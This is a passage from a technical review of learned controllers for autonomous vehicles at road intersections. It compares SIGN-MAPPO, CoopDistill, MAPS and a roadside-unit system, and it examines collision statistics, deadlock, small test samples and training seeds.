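The same driving gives a collision rate anywhere from 1% to 9%. With the defaults, every car gets through, because the 20 that crashed inside the crossing drive on and SUMO moves the 40 stuck cars to the other side. In a real test, the settings would also affect the other cars, because a teleported or removed car frees the road for those behind it. The defaults therefore make gridlock look milder, and they end a stuck car's wait at the line after 300 seconds.

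Yan and colleagues are among the few who describe their simulator settings. They kept SUMO's full safety checks on, removed any cars that still collided, and left those cars out of the throughput. Their controller therefore gets no credit for cars that crash, but the wreck never blocks the junction.

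## SIGN-MAPPO: completion, collisions and travel time under faulty communication

Most of the controllers described so far need current information about every car near the crossing, but radio messages can arrive late or not at all. In October 2026, Fan and colleagues introduced SIGN-MAPPO to handle these delays and losses in traffic where half of the drivers are human and send no messages. In its main test, 97.53% of vehicles got across and 0.10% collided. Five of the six other controllers in the comparison each beat it on at least one measure.

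### How a request becomes a decision

Each approach to the simulated crossing has one left-turn lane and two lanes going straight. The CAV at the front of a lane chooses Stop or Go ten times a second over the last 55 m before the line. Each choice takes four steps:

1. The car's computer gathers the latest report it has on each nearby vehicle. If a new report is late or missing, it keeps the old one. It then links the vehicles in a graph, with one kind of link between vehicles whose paths cross and another between the first two cars in a lane.
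2. A small network predicts what each human driver will do from up to 30 past observations of the car, including its speed, its hesitations and its waiting time. It outputs three probabilities: that the car is moving off, that it will enter the crossing within a second, and that its driver is aggressive.
3. The learned policy reads the graph and picks Stop or Go. It is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each linked vehicle. The car sends its choice, with a time stamp, to the other CAVs at the front of their lanes.
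4. A fixed procedure called arbitration decides whether the car may act on a Go. It ranks the car's own request among the Go requests it has received and works down the list, keeping each request that doesn't conflict with one it has already kept. It also changes Go to Stop if a human driver in or near the crossing would be in the way.

The ranking uses a priority score:

$$P=0.4\,w+0.3\,\bar n+0.2\,\frac{n}{n+n_c}+0.1\,(1-d)$$

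Here $w$ is the car's waiting time, $\bar n$ is the number of vehicles on its approach and $d$ is its distance to the line, all scaled between 0 and 1. The third term compares the unscaled count $n$ with the count $n_c$ on the busiest conflicting approach. Waiting time matters most, followed by the queue.

To find conflicts, the program estimates when each car will enter and leave the area where their paths meet. The overlap is

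$$o=\max\left(0,\ \min(t_1^{\text{out}},t_2^{\text{out}})-\max(t_1^{\text{in}},t_2^{\text{in}})\right)$$

If one car would occupy the area from 2.0 to 3.1 seconds from now and another from 2.8 to 4.0, their times overlap by 0.3 seconds, so only one may keep its Go.

Each CAV runs arbitration on its own information, so two cars can reach incompatible decisions. Suppose cars A and B have crossing paths and B's first Go request never reaches A. A has no rival request, so it keeps its Go. B has A's request but ranks itself higher, so it keeps its Go too. Old position reports can also cause the opposite error, in which each car ranks the other higher and both stop. Most such errors should be brief because the cars repeat the exchange every tenth of a second. If arbitration has rejected every Go and vehicles have been waiting for a long time, a "progress check" rechecks the rejected requests and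 may release one that passes the conflict checks.

SIGN-MAPPO trains its policy with multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The reward depends on what the car did after arbitration, so the policy could learn to always request Go and leave the decisions to that fixed procedure. To discourage this, the reward falls whenever arbitration rejects a Go. Early in training, an extra term pushes the policy toward the choice that the conflict checks recommend.

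The policy still relied heavily on arbitration. By the end of training, arbitration changed 20–25% of all choices, and cars carried out a Go in 12–15% of cases. Arbitration never turns a Stop into a Go, so it must have rejected around 60% of the Go requests. A waiting car can repeat the same request ten times a second, which inflates that figure.

### Seven controllers on the same traffic

Fan and colleagues ran each controller 45 times with 90 vehicles, or 4,050 vehicles in all. A run could last up to ten minutes. Hesitant, normal and aggressive human drivers were equally common. The rivals were:

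- A time-to-collision rule, which estimates each car's arrival time from its distance and speed and stops the lower-priority car if two arrival times are too close.
- FCFS, which ranks vehicles by when they come within 55 m of the line and lets cars without conflicts go together.
- The robot-vehicle controller that Wang, Li and colleagues tested on the Colorado Springs layouts, retrained for this crossing.
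- MLP-MAPPO and Attn-MAPPO, two plainer learners without the graph links or the intention modules. The first uses an ordinary neural network and the second uses attention over all the selected vehicles.
- All-Go, which tells every CAV at the front of its lane to go.

The last two columns of the table convert the percentages into vehicles.

| Controller | Got across (%) | Collided (%) | Average travel time (s) | Vehicles not across | Vehicles in a collision |
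|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGN-MAPPO | 97.53 | 0.10 | 35.28 | 100 | 4 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 100.00 | 0.20 | 97.47 | 0 | 8 |
| Robot-vehicle controller | 92.56 | 0.00 | 52.89 | 301 | 0 |
| FCFS | 92.30 | 1.17 | 58.18 | 312 | 47 |
| MLP-MAPPO | 74.64 | 3.89 | 31.13 | 1,027 | 158 |
| Attn-MAPPO | 73.04 | 6.68 | 30.00 | 1,092 | 271 |
| All-Go | 70.02 | 6.56 | 30.37 | 1,214 | 266 |

No controller was best on all three measures. The time-to-collision rule got every vehicle across, the robot-vehicle controller had no collisions, and Attn-MAPPO had the shortest travel time. SIGN-MAPPO was best on none of them, but it came close to the best on completion and collisions with about a third of the time-to-collision rule's travel time. It also beat FCFS on all three. The short travel times in the last three rows leave out the quarter or more of the vehicles that never got across.

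The collision rates at the top of the table are too close to rank. SIGN-MAPPO's rate is half that of the time-to-collision rule, but the difference is about four vehicles in 4,050. If each collision involved two vehicles, SIGN-MAPPO had two collisions and the rule had four. Two equally safe controllers with six collisions in total would have a split at least this uneven 69% of the time. The robot-vehicle controller's zero is no stronger evidence, since two equally safe controllers with two collisions in total would have a two-to-zero split half the time.

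The completion rate is also uncertain. Fan and colleagues tested the same trained policy in ten further scenarios, including one with the same "high demand" label as the main test. In that scenario, 100% of vehicles crossed in an average of 44.70 seconds, against 97.53% in 35.28 seconds in the main test. They don't explain the difference. The gap in travel time could come entirely from leaving out the 100 vehicles that didn't finish the main test, since its average would also have been 44.70 seconds if each of them had taken about 417 seconds. The average completion rate also doesn't show how those 100 were spread over the runs. They could be two or three vehicles in each run, or most of the traffic in two jammed runs.

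### What a controller that never yields reveals

All-Go is a null controller with no learned policy and no arbitration, so its results show what happens in the simulated traffic when the CAVs don't coordinate. Even then, 70% of vehicles got across.

The two plain learners look much worse when compared with All-Go. MLP-MAPPO's completion rate of 74.64% is only 15% of the way from All-Go's rate to a perfect score. Attn-MAPPO gets 10% of the way, and SIGN-MAPPO gets 92%. MLP-MAPPO did learn something about safety, since its collision rate was 41% lower than All-Go's. Attn-MAPPO had slightly more collisions than All-Go, and by these measures its driving after training was hardly distinguishable from always going.

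Under All-Go, in which cars never yield, 1,214 vehicles failed to get across. At least 948 of them were not in any collision, so most were probably stuck in a jam.

The comparison lacks one more null controller, All-Go with arbitration switched on. Every CAV would always request Go, and the fixed procedure would make all the decisions. If this did almost as well as SIGN-MAPPO, the learned policy would add little. The robot-vehicle study also lacks this comparison.

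### What intentions add

Fan and colleagues tested the two intention modules by removing them one at a time. Without the exchange of requests between CAVs, completion fell from 97.53% to 90.77% and collisions rose from 0.10% to 1.22% (from about four vehicles to 49). Average travel time, which covers only the vehicles that got across, rose only slightly, from 35.28 to 35.85 seconds.

*IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) adds support from a different learner, in which vehicles send each other forecasts of their own next choices. At a four-way intersection, all the CAVs arrived in 89.7% of test runs, compared with 65.3% without communication. CommNet, an older method in which vehicles share what they observe but not what they intend, reached only 41.0%, so communication alone didn't guarantee an improvement. With IntNet, collisions became more common as traffic grew, from none with two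 CAVs to 5.2% of runs with ten. Parada and colleagues left delays and lost messages to future work, so these results assume that every message arrives on time.

The evidence for the module that predicts human intentions is weaker. Fan and colleagues tested removing it only in traffic where 65% of human drivers were hesitant. Without it, all vehicles still got across, but collisions rose from 0.09% to 0.34% and travel time from 43.90 to 49.88 seconds. Arbitration also had to change half of the policy's choices, up from 35%. The module clearly saves time in that traffic, but its effect in the main test, which had equal numbers of each kind of driver, is unknown.

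The predictor classified drivers as aggressive or not with 89.87% accuracy on 1,954 recorded histories. The reported figures imply that only 167 of the histories belonged to aggressive drivers, so a predictor that always answered "not aggressive" would have been right 91.5% of the time. The trained predictor did recognize 111 of the 167, but it also wrongly labelled 142 other histories as aggressive, so most of its "aggressive" labels were wrong.

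For safety, the predictor's more important output is whether a human driver is about to enter the crossing. In a separate test, it missed 18 of 162 entries and gave about 173 false alarms. False alarms can cause delays, while a missed entry leaves the car dependent on the cruder check of speeds and distances in arbitration.

### Late and lost messages

Fan and colleagues tested the trained policy with vehicle reports that arrived 30 to 180 milliseconds late, and then with 10% to 50% of reports missing. They compared each run with one that had the same traffic and perfect communication. Completion and collisions barely changed, but travel time rose by one to two standard deviations of its normal variation between runs, as cars with old information mostly waited longer.

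A second set of tests degraded the exchange of requests over the same ranges, while vehicle reports arrived 60 milliseconds late and 3% of them were lost. All three measures stayed within about a third of a standard deviation. Removing the exchange altogether had raised collisions twelvefold, but partial loss probably had little effect because requests are repeated. At 50% loss, the chance that five messages in a row all fail is 1 in 32, if the simulator drops each one independently, so a request nearly always gets through within half a second. The exchange must break down somewhere between 50% and 100% loss, which the tests didn't cover.

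At 50% loss, the typical position report is only about a tenth of a second older than usual. A car at the 50 km/h target speed moves 1.4 m in that time. Five missed reports in a row would make the error almost 7 m, which is longer than a car.

Real losses are unlikely to be independent. Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *CooperScene*, put commercial radios on three cars and a roadside unit and drove through real intersections, ramps and car parks. Delay and packet loss fluctuated as the cars moved, signals interfered and radios competed for the channel. If a period of heavy loss lasts a second or two, many messages fail together, and repeating them every tenth of a second helps much less.

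The range of delays in the SIGN-MAPPO tests looks realistic. In *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*, Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) simulated car radios that broadcast ten safety messages a second, each with a digital signature designed to withstand quantum computers. The average delay was about 52 milliseconds, and 95% of messages arrived within 98 milliseconds. Message loss was the bigger problem. When an obstacle such as a corner building blocked the direct line between sender and receiver, the radios never reached the required 90% delivery, even with the shorter signatures in use today. The loss tests for SIGN-MAPPO start at 10%, the most that requirement allows, so they cover conditions that could easily occur at a real crossing.

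Fan and colleagues report these tests in a way that hides changes in collisions. They divide each change by the standard deviation between runs, which is large for a rare event. If the four vehicles that collided in the main test did so in two separate runs, the standard deviation of the collision rate is about 0.46 percentage points. A rise from 0.10% to 0.56%, more than fivefold, would appear as a change of one unit on a chart whose shaded reference band runs from −3 to 3. The plotted changes are close to zero, which rules out a large rise, but the number of colliding vehicles at each setting would be more informative.

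Unpredictable drivers raised the collision rate far more than faulty communication did. In the hardest scenario, 70% of human drivers were aggressive, and every 12 to 22 seconds one driver did something abrupt, such as braking hard or forcing a lane change. The collision rate rose from 0.099% in ordinary high demand to 8.42%, about 85 times as high. Completion stayed at 100% and travel time fell slightly, from 44.70 to 43.07 seconds, so those two measures alone would not show that the scenario was harder than ordinary high demand.

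### No collisions, but no crossing either

One controller in SIGN-MAPPO's tests had no collisions, but 301 vehicles never got across. In *CoopDistill*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in several well-known controllers. They simulated an intersection with six to eight vehicles, all on the road from the start, and gave them 60 seconds to clear it. CAVs made up 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the vehicles, with 120 runs at each level.

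The new controller, CoopDistill, starts from an optimizer that adjusts the cars' speeds along fixed paths. The optimizer treats the crossing as a potential game, in which any change that benefits one car also improves a shared score. A learned policy then proposes corrections to each car's acceleration, arrival time at the conflict and path, which can shift sideways by up to 3 m. Before acting, the program simulates the next three seconds with and without the corrections. It applies them only if it predicts no collision involving a CAV and at least as much progress as with the optimizer alone.

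In the table, success means that every vehicle cleared the intersection in time without colliding, leaving the road or breaking the limits on vehicle movement.

| Controller | Successful runs (%) | Runs in which a CAV collided (%) | Vehicles across (%) | Average delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCFS reservations | 60.0 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Auction for priority | 78.5 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 13.6 |
| Bargaining optimizer | 77.1 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 13.0 |
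| Potential-game optimizer | 86.9 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 11.5 |
| MAPPO | 78.5 | 0.8 | 87.6 | 11.8 |
| Deep Q-learning | 74.8 | 0.6 | 83.0 | 14.0 |
| CoopDistill | 89.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 10.6 |

FCFS failed in 192 of its 480 runs but had no collisions involving a CAV, so ranking controllers by collision rate alone would place it level with CoopDistill. The auction also had no collisions, yet it succeeded exactly as often as MAPPO, which had collisions in about four runs.

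The zeros in the collision column also don't cover crashes between two human drivers. Those crashes count as failed runs, so some of the failures may be crashes, but most are probably blockages. In FCFS's failed runs, an average of 46% of the vehicles, or about three of seven, didn't get across, which suggests that groups of cars held each other up.

Fang and colleagues chose test scenes in which the potential-game optimizer had failed or been slow. These scenes are harder than normal traffic, so the failure rates can't be used to predict how often these controllers would block an ordinary crossing. The selection also puts the optimizer at a disadvantage against the other controllers. CoopDistill's lead over it is only 2.1 percentage points, or about ten runs, and part of that could come from the choice of scenes. When all the vehicles were CAVs, both controllers succeeded in every run. FCFS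 did much worse than the optimizer even though the scenes were chosen to be hard for the optimizer.

In their delay figures, each unfinished vehicle counts as if it had cleared at the 60-second deadline. Applying the same rule to the SIGN-MAPPO comparison, which has a ten-minute limit, changes the order. SIGN-MAPPO's average travel time rises from 35 to 49 seconds, the robot-vehicle controller's rises to 94, and the time-to-collision rule's stays at 97. All-Go goes from second fastest to slowest, at 201 seconds.

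Ten minutes is an upper limit, since many vehicles reached the crossing after the run began. But All-Go loses its lead over SIGN-MAPPO once an unfinished vehicle counts for more than 48 seconds. The rule's weakness is that the penalty depends on the run length the experimenter chooses.

### Deadlock and time-outs

In one failure in the *CoopDistill* study, seven vehicles controlled by the potential-game optimizer entered the intersection and yielded to one another until none could move, though they hadn't collided. Changing their speeds couldn't help because their paths still overlapped. CoopDistill cleared the same scene by moving some cars sideways to make room for others.

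This is a deadlock. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, define it with a graph that has an arrow from car $i$ to car $j$ whenever $i$ is waiting for $j$. The cars are in deadlock if the arrows form a loop:

$$i_1\to i_2\to\cdots\to i_k\to i_1$$

The smallest loop has two cars. A car going straight stops to let an oncoming car turn left, while the oncoming car waits for the first car to pass. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes a loop of four cars inside the crossing, each standing where the next one needs to go.

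A time-out shows only that some vehicle had not crossed when the run ended. The cause may be a deadlock, a long queue, or a car that keeps losing its turn while others cross. More time would clear the queue and may eventually let the delayed car cross, but it won't clear a deadlock unless some car changes its decision. Studies that report only completion rates therefore don't distinguish slow controllers from deadlocked ones. To tell them apart, researchers can look for loops of waiting cars, as Cheng and colleagues do, or raise the time limit and see whether completion improves.

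Safety checks often cause deadlock, because they usually respond to a predicted conflict by braking. If both cars brake, they avoid a collision but still block each other's path. Stricter checks cause this more often. These deadlocks don't show up in collision counts, because the cars stop without colliding.

Cars can deadlock even when they communicate by radio. Cheng and colleagues searched for traffic scenes that cause deadlock in two driving systems, one of which lets cars communicate. Their search found 188.2 such scenes on average, against 58.8 for the best existing method. Because the search targeted deadlocks, these counts don't measure how often they would happen on the road.

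Reserving a car's whole path before it enters prevents the loop of four inside the crossing, because no car enters without space to leave. Human drivers don't make reservations, which may be partly why FCFS failed so often in the *CoopDistill* tests. *A-DRIVE* (2022), a paper on detecting and recovering from deadlocks, cites earlier work that uses formal verification to design deadlock-free intersection rules.

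Another option is to have a roadside unit that sees the whole scene choose who goes, as in *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *CoSafe* treats deadlock and stalling as hazards, alongside collisions and missed stop signals, and overrides only the cars whose plans would cause one of them. Across seven driving systems, this cut safety violations by an average of 87.8%.

SIGN-MAPPO's progress check is a decentralized version of the same idea, in which each car uses its own information to decide whether it should be the one to go. Fan and colleagues didn't test the controller without the check, and they don't say whether the 100 vehicles that failed to get across were deadlocked or just at the back of a queue.

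## MAPS: what zero collisions in 100 test runs can show

In July 2026, Lifshits and colleagues introduced MAPS (Master-Agent Proto-plan System), a learned controller that got every car across without a collision in all 100 of its test runs. The robot-vehicle controller in the SIGN-MAPPO tests also had no collisions, but many vehicles did not get across. The MAPS test was small and reused the traffic layouts from training, so it gives little evidence of how often MAPS would collide in other traffic.

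| Controller | Collisions in 900 training runs | Failures in 100 test runs | Average steps to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | 21 | 0 | 7.8 |
| VN-MADDPG | 132 | 35 | 12.7 |
| QMIXwD | 147 | 31 | 13.2 |

Because Lifshits and colleagues count time-outs as collisions, some of the rivals' test failures may be cars that were still waiting.

### One plan for all the cars

Each run starts with five cars heading for a four-way crossing at 20 m/s. MAPS controls three of them, and the other two keep a constant speed whatever happens. Once a second, a central network called the master broadcasts four numbers between −1 and 1, which Lifshits and colleagues call a "proto-plan". A second network in each controlled car, the worker, uses them to choose between accelerating and decelerating.

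The numbers have no preset meaning such as "car 1 yields"; they acquire meaning as the master and the workers train together. The workers are copies of one network and don't observe other cars, so their information about those cars comes only through the plan.

Lifshits and colleagues chose this design because, if the master gave each car its own command, the number of possible combinations of commands would double with every car added. The plan stays at four numbers however many cars receive it. The design also lets them retrain the master and the workers separately.

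Under the workers' reward of 50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for each step, the 4.9 steps that MAPS saves over VN-MADDPG would be worth a collision risk of 7%. The master's reward at each step is that of the worst-off car:

$$R_t=\min_{i\in A_t} r_t^{\,i}$$

where $A_t$ is the set of cars that have not yet reached their destinations. The aim is to stop the master from sacrificing one car for the benefit of the others. The master gains nothing when the first cars get across, because the cars still on their way score −5, so it does best by getting the last car through quickly.

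Training took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. Both networks learned during the first 300 runs. Only the workers' network learned during the next 300, and only the master's after that. Freezing one network keeps its behavior stable while the other learns.

### What 100 clean runs rule out

Suppose MAPS fails in a share $p$ of all runs. The chance of 100 clean runs in a row is then $(1-p)^{100}$. This is 37% if $p$ is 1%, and 13% if $p$ is 2%, so a controller that fails once in every 50 runs could easily pass the test. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record has only a 5% chance. For $n$ runs,

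$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody had a given side effect. For 100 runs the bound is 2.95%, or about 3%. With five cars per run, a collision rate that high would mean one collision for every 170 cars, or about three an hour at a crossing that carries 500 cars an hour.

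Ruling out lower rates takes many more clean runs.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to real roads. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. In simulation, MAPS could finish 3,000 test runs in a little over an hour if they take no longer than training runs.

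The two rivals' results are also uncertain, but not enough to close the gap. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends the Wilson interval or an exact method for rates near 0% or 100%, where the common "plus or minus" formula is unreliable. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, the Wilson interval, as *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) states it, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

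with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. VN-MADDPG's 35 failures give a range of 26% to 45%, and QMIXwD's 31 give 23% to 41%. The test can't tell which rival is better, but MAPS clearly did better than both on these layouts.

### How many different tests were there?

Lifshits and colleagues designed 18 traffic scenes by hand, varying where the cars come from, where they turn and how far away they start. They rotated each scene to face all four directions, which gave 72 layouts, so that the networks would not favour one direction. They drew the layouts for both the 900 training runs and the 100 test runs at random from these 72. MAPS had therefore trained on each layout 12 or 13 times on average before the test.

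The trained networks also made their choices without randomness during the test. This is a reasonable way to check whether training has settled on a reliable strategy, but it means that the same start always leads to the same run. All cars start at the same speed, and each layout appears to fix their starting positions. If it does, the number of distinct tests is the number of different layouts that came up, which on average is

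$$72\left(1-\left(\tfrac{71}{72}\right)^{100}\right)\approx 54$$

The other 46 runs or so were exact repeats.

The bound of about 3% still holds for the 72 layouts themselves, so two of them could end in a collision. If two did, 100 random draws would miss both about 6% of the time. Lifshits and colleagues could have removed this doubt by testing each layout once, which would have taken 72 runs instead of 100.

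The evidence is much weaker for traffic that is new to MAPS. Rotating a scene doesn't change the traffic problem, so the 54 layouts amount to only 18 scenes. If those scenes were a random sample of new situations, zero collisions would put the failure rate below 15%, compared with 5.4% if all 54 layouts counted separately. Even 15% is too optimistic, because the scenes were neither a random sample of traffic nor new to the controller.

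The same problem affects other tests of learned controllers. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a program without randomness that played a game from 200 random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's random choices. It produced only 103 different games, and 98 of the seeds led to the same game. For robot hands, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, however often they tried each one. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) computes exact bounds on the failure rate of learned controllers. It draws a fresh random start for every test run because the bounds are valid only if the runs are independent.

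### Could MAPS have memorized the layouts?

Memorizing the layouts would not be hard. A car that starts 75 m away at 20 m/s reaches the crossing in less than four seconds, so it chooses between accelerating and decelerating about four times before it enters, which gives 16 possible sequences. The master has roughly 69,000 adjustable weights, more than enough to recognize 72 starting positions.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained players on between 100 and 16,000 levels of one video game, and even those trained on 16,000 did noticeably worse on new levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommended training on 500 levels of each game and testing on others. MAPS receives a few positions and speeds, which are simpler than a game screen, so the drop in performance on new scenes may be smaller. Testing MAPS on new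 scenes would show whether it is, as long as all four rotations of each test scene stayed out of training.

One experiment with MAPS suggests that the cars learned something about the layouts. Lifshits and colleagues kept the trained workers and changed only the plan they received. Averaged over 400 runs, the total reward was 56.6 with the master's plan, 25.7 with random numbers in its place and −304.7 with four zeros. They conclude that the plan is essential for coordination.

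The result for random numbers suggests that the workers depend little on the master's plan. Five cars that all cross safely in 7.8 steps would earn 5 × (50 − 5 × 7.8) = 55, close to the 56.6, so the score is probably the sum over all five cars. If so, a collision lowers a run's score by more than 300 points, and the drop of 31 points amounts to at most one extra collision in ten runs. The workers couldn't see each other and were receiving noise, yet they seem to have collided much less often than the two rivals. One explanation is that on a familiar layout, a car can work out most of what it needs to do from its own position and speed. The collapse with four zeros shows that the workers react to the plan, but the trained master may never send a plan like that.

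### Collisions per run and per vehicle

MAPS's collision rate is a share of runs, while the rate for SIGN-MAPPO is a share of vehicles: 0.10%, in runs of 90 vehicles. If each crash involves two vehicles and crashes are independent, a share $q$ of vehicles colliding in runs of $N$ vehicles means that the share of runs with a crash is

$$P\approx 1-e^{-Nq/2}$$

For SIGN-MAPPO this gives 1 − e^(−0.045), or a crash in about 4.4% of runs. The count behind the percentage gives the same answer, since four vehicles in two crashes would mean a crash in two of the 45 runs. At the same collision rate per vehicle, runs with five vehicles would have a crash 0.25% of the time, and runs with 1,000 vehicles 39% of the time.

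A controller tested in short runs with few cars will therefore look safer when crashes are counted per run. The next table gives 95% upper bounds in both units, assuming two vehicles per crash and at most one crash per run.

| Controller | Test | Crashes | Upper bound, share of runs | Upper bound, share of vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | 100 runs of 5 vehicles | 0 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Robot-vehicle controller, in the SIGN-MAPPO tests | 45 runs of 90 | 0 | 6.4% | 0.15% |
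| SIGN-MAPPO | 45 runs of 90 | 2 | 13% | 0.31% |

Per vehicle, SIGN-MAPPO's two crashes among 4,050 vehicles are stronger evidence of safety than MAPS's zero among 500. SIGN-MAPPO may still not be the safer controller, because Lifshits and colleagues picked scenes in which the cars' paths conflict, so a car in their test probably faced more danger than one in ordinary traffic. The bounds per vehicle are also rougher than those per run, since cars in the same run affect each other. Fan and colleagues varied the traffic in their tests with three random seeds and used freshly generated vehicles, but they too tested a single trained policy.

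### From three cars to five

To test whether the plan works for larger groups, Lifshits and colleagues built the master with room for five cars and filled the unused places with zeros. They trained it with one learning car, then with three, and then let it control five without further training. It succeeded in 94 of 100 runs, and the other six ended in collisions.

The Wilson interval for 94 out of 100 is 87.5% to 97.2%, so the true failure rate could be from about one run in 36 to one in eight. If these tests also drew on the 72 layouts, the six failures probably came from only about four layouts, and the interval understates the uncertainty.

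The step from three cars to five may also be smaller than it seems. The layouts already contained five cars, so the test probably added no traffic and replaced the two constant-speed cars with ones MAPS controlled. That gives the master more cars to coordinate but removes the two that would never yield. The current master cannot handle a sixth car. As a next step, Lifshits and colleagues propose a network that accepts any number of cars.

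### One random seed and scores near 80%

Each controller was trained with a single random seed, which determines the networks' initial weights and the random choices during training. For MAPS, the seed was 42. Lifshits and colleagues fixed the seed to make the results reproducible. They promise to discuss the implications, but their list of limitations doesn't mention the seed.

Seeds can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of one algorithm with identical settings, in which only the seed changed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give methods for working out how many seeds a comparison needs. The standard formula for the number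 of training runs per controller is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the spread between training runs that differ only in their seed. The two $z$ values, typically 1.96 and 0.84, set the tolerated chances of a false alarm and of a miss. With the spread measured in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds and a gain of 2 points takes about 100.

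MAPS's lead over the better rival is 31 points, large enough that a few seeds would probably confirm it. If the spread between seeds were 20 points, about seven would be enough, but one seed provides no estimate of the spread. Lifshits and colleagues report that MAPS's lower number of training collisions is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but their test treats the 900 runs as independent, although they all belong to one training process. The test therefore shows only that these particular training processes differed, and another seed could change the gap.

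The paper's experiments with variants of MAPS show that its success depends on the details of training. With plans of two, four, eight and 16 numbers, the success rates were 70%, 80%, 78% and 72%. The four-number version has the same design as the model that scored 100% in the main test. Lifshits and colleagues explain that the variants trained in a single phase, while the final model trained with one car and then with three. The order of training would then account for 20 percentage points, more than the largest difference between plan sizes, though with only one seed, part of that gap could be luck.

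The evidence for using exactly four numbers is weak. If each success rate comes from 100 runs, the confidence interval for 80% is 71% to 87%, which includes the results for eight and 16 numbers. The evidence for rewarding the master by its worst-off car is also incomplete. When Lifshits and colleagues used the average reward instead, the success rate in testing was 80%, the same as with the worst-off rule and single-phase training. They don't say which kind of training the average-reward version had. If it was single-phase, the choice of rule made no difference to the success rate.

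### The missing baselines

Lifshits and colleagues compared MAPS only with controllers that also learn to coordinate from positions and speeds. They left out learned controllers with safety checks or built-in models of other drivers, because those would make it hard to tell whether a better result came from the plan or from the extra parts. This suits their stated aim of a proof of concept for the plan, but the comparison doesn't show whether MAPS is a good way to get cars through a crossing, since a simple rule might do as well.

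Lifshits and colleagues gave the competing methods the same 900 training runs as MAPS, which may be too few. VN-MADDPG had 10,000 training runs in its original tests, which used three cars in a different simulator, and about 97% of runs succeeded by the end. Lifshits and colleagues take the competing methods' high failure rates as confirmation that their scenes require real coordination, but undertrained methods would also fail often on easy scenes.

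The study doesn't compare MAPS with a traffic light or a first-come-first-served rule. Leaving out the light matters little, because lights work best with a steady flow of cars and each run has only five. A reservation manager would be a much better test. It could reserve paths in advance for the two cars that drive at constant speed and fit the other three around them. Testing a controller that tells every car to keep going, like All-Go in the SIGN-MAPPO tests, would also show how many of the layouts need any coordination.

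To make sure that every scene had a solution, Lifshits and colleagues checked each one with hand-written rules until they had a crossing without collisions. This is close to a baseline, but they don't report how long those crossings took, so it is unclear whether MAPS's 7.8 steps are faster.

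## From simulation to the road: a roadside prototype and driverless cars in service

MAPS passed 100 test runs on traffic layouts used in its training. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller in 10,000 runs and also at a crossing where it had not trained. They then built the system on a university campus, with one real car. Driverless taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public streets, but their operators and regulators use different measures from the simulation studies.

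### A roadside unit that steers the cars

In Yu and colleagues' system, a computer at the crossing scans the whole scene with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and sends each CAV its acceleration and steering. MAPS only broadcasts a plan, and the cars set their own speeds. Yu and colleagues tested their system in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator. Each run had five vehicles and up to three pedestrians, and the computer controlled one, two or three of the vehicles.

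The policy learned in two stages. The first used recordings of real traffic at German intersections, so the learner could pick up basic driving without crashing. It had separate networks for left turns, right turns and going straight. Each network $\pi$ adjusts its choices to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\mathbb{E}\left[-Q(o,\pi(o))+\lambda\,\lVert \pi(o)-a\rVert^2\right]$$

where $o$ is what the unit observes for a car, $a$ is what the human driver did and $Q$ estimates the future reward. The second term pulls the policy toward the human's choice. The training of $Q$ also pushes down its estimates for actions that don't appear in the recordings, since the learner has no way to find out whether they would work. In the second stage, the networks trained further in CARLA with MAPPO, the method that SIGN-MAPPO uses.

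| Controller | Cars it controlled | Failed runs (%) | Average time to cross (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside unit | 1 | 0.01 | 5.52 |
| Roadside unit | 2 | 0.03 | 5.49 |
| Roadside unit | 3 | 0.02 | 5.25 |
| Roadside unit, campus crossing not used in training | 3 | 0.02 | 5.15 |
| Autoware | 1 | 5.31 | 5.77 |

If each row covers 10,000 runs, the roadside unit failed between one and three times per row. Those counts are too small to show whether extra cars make the task harder. With two failures in 10,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.06%, or one run in 1,600, far below the 3% bound for MAPS. The campus result is also better evidence than anything in the MAPS study that a policy can handle a new crossing, though it covers only one.

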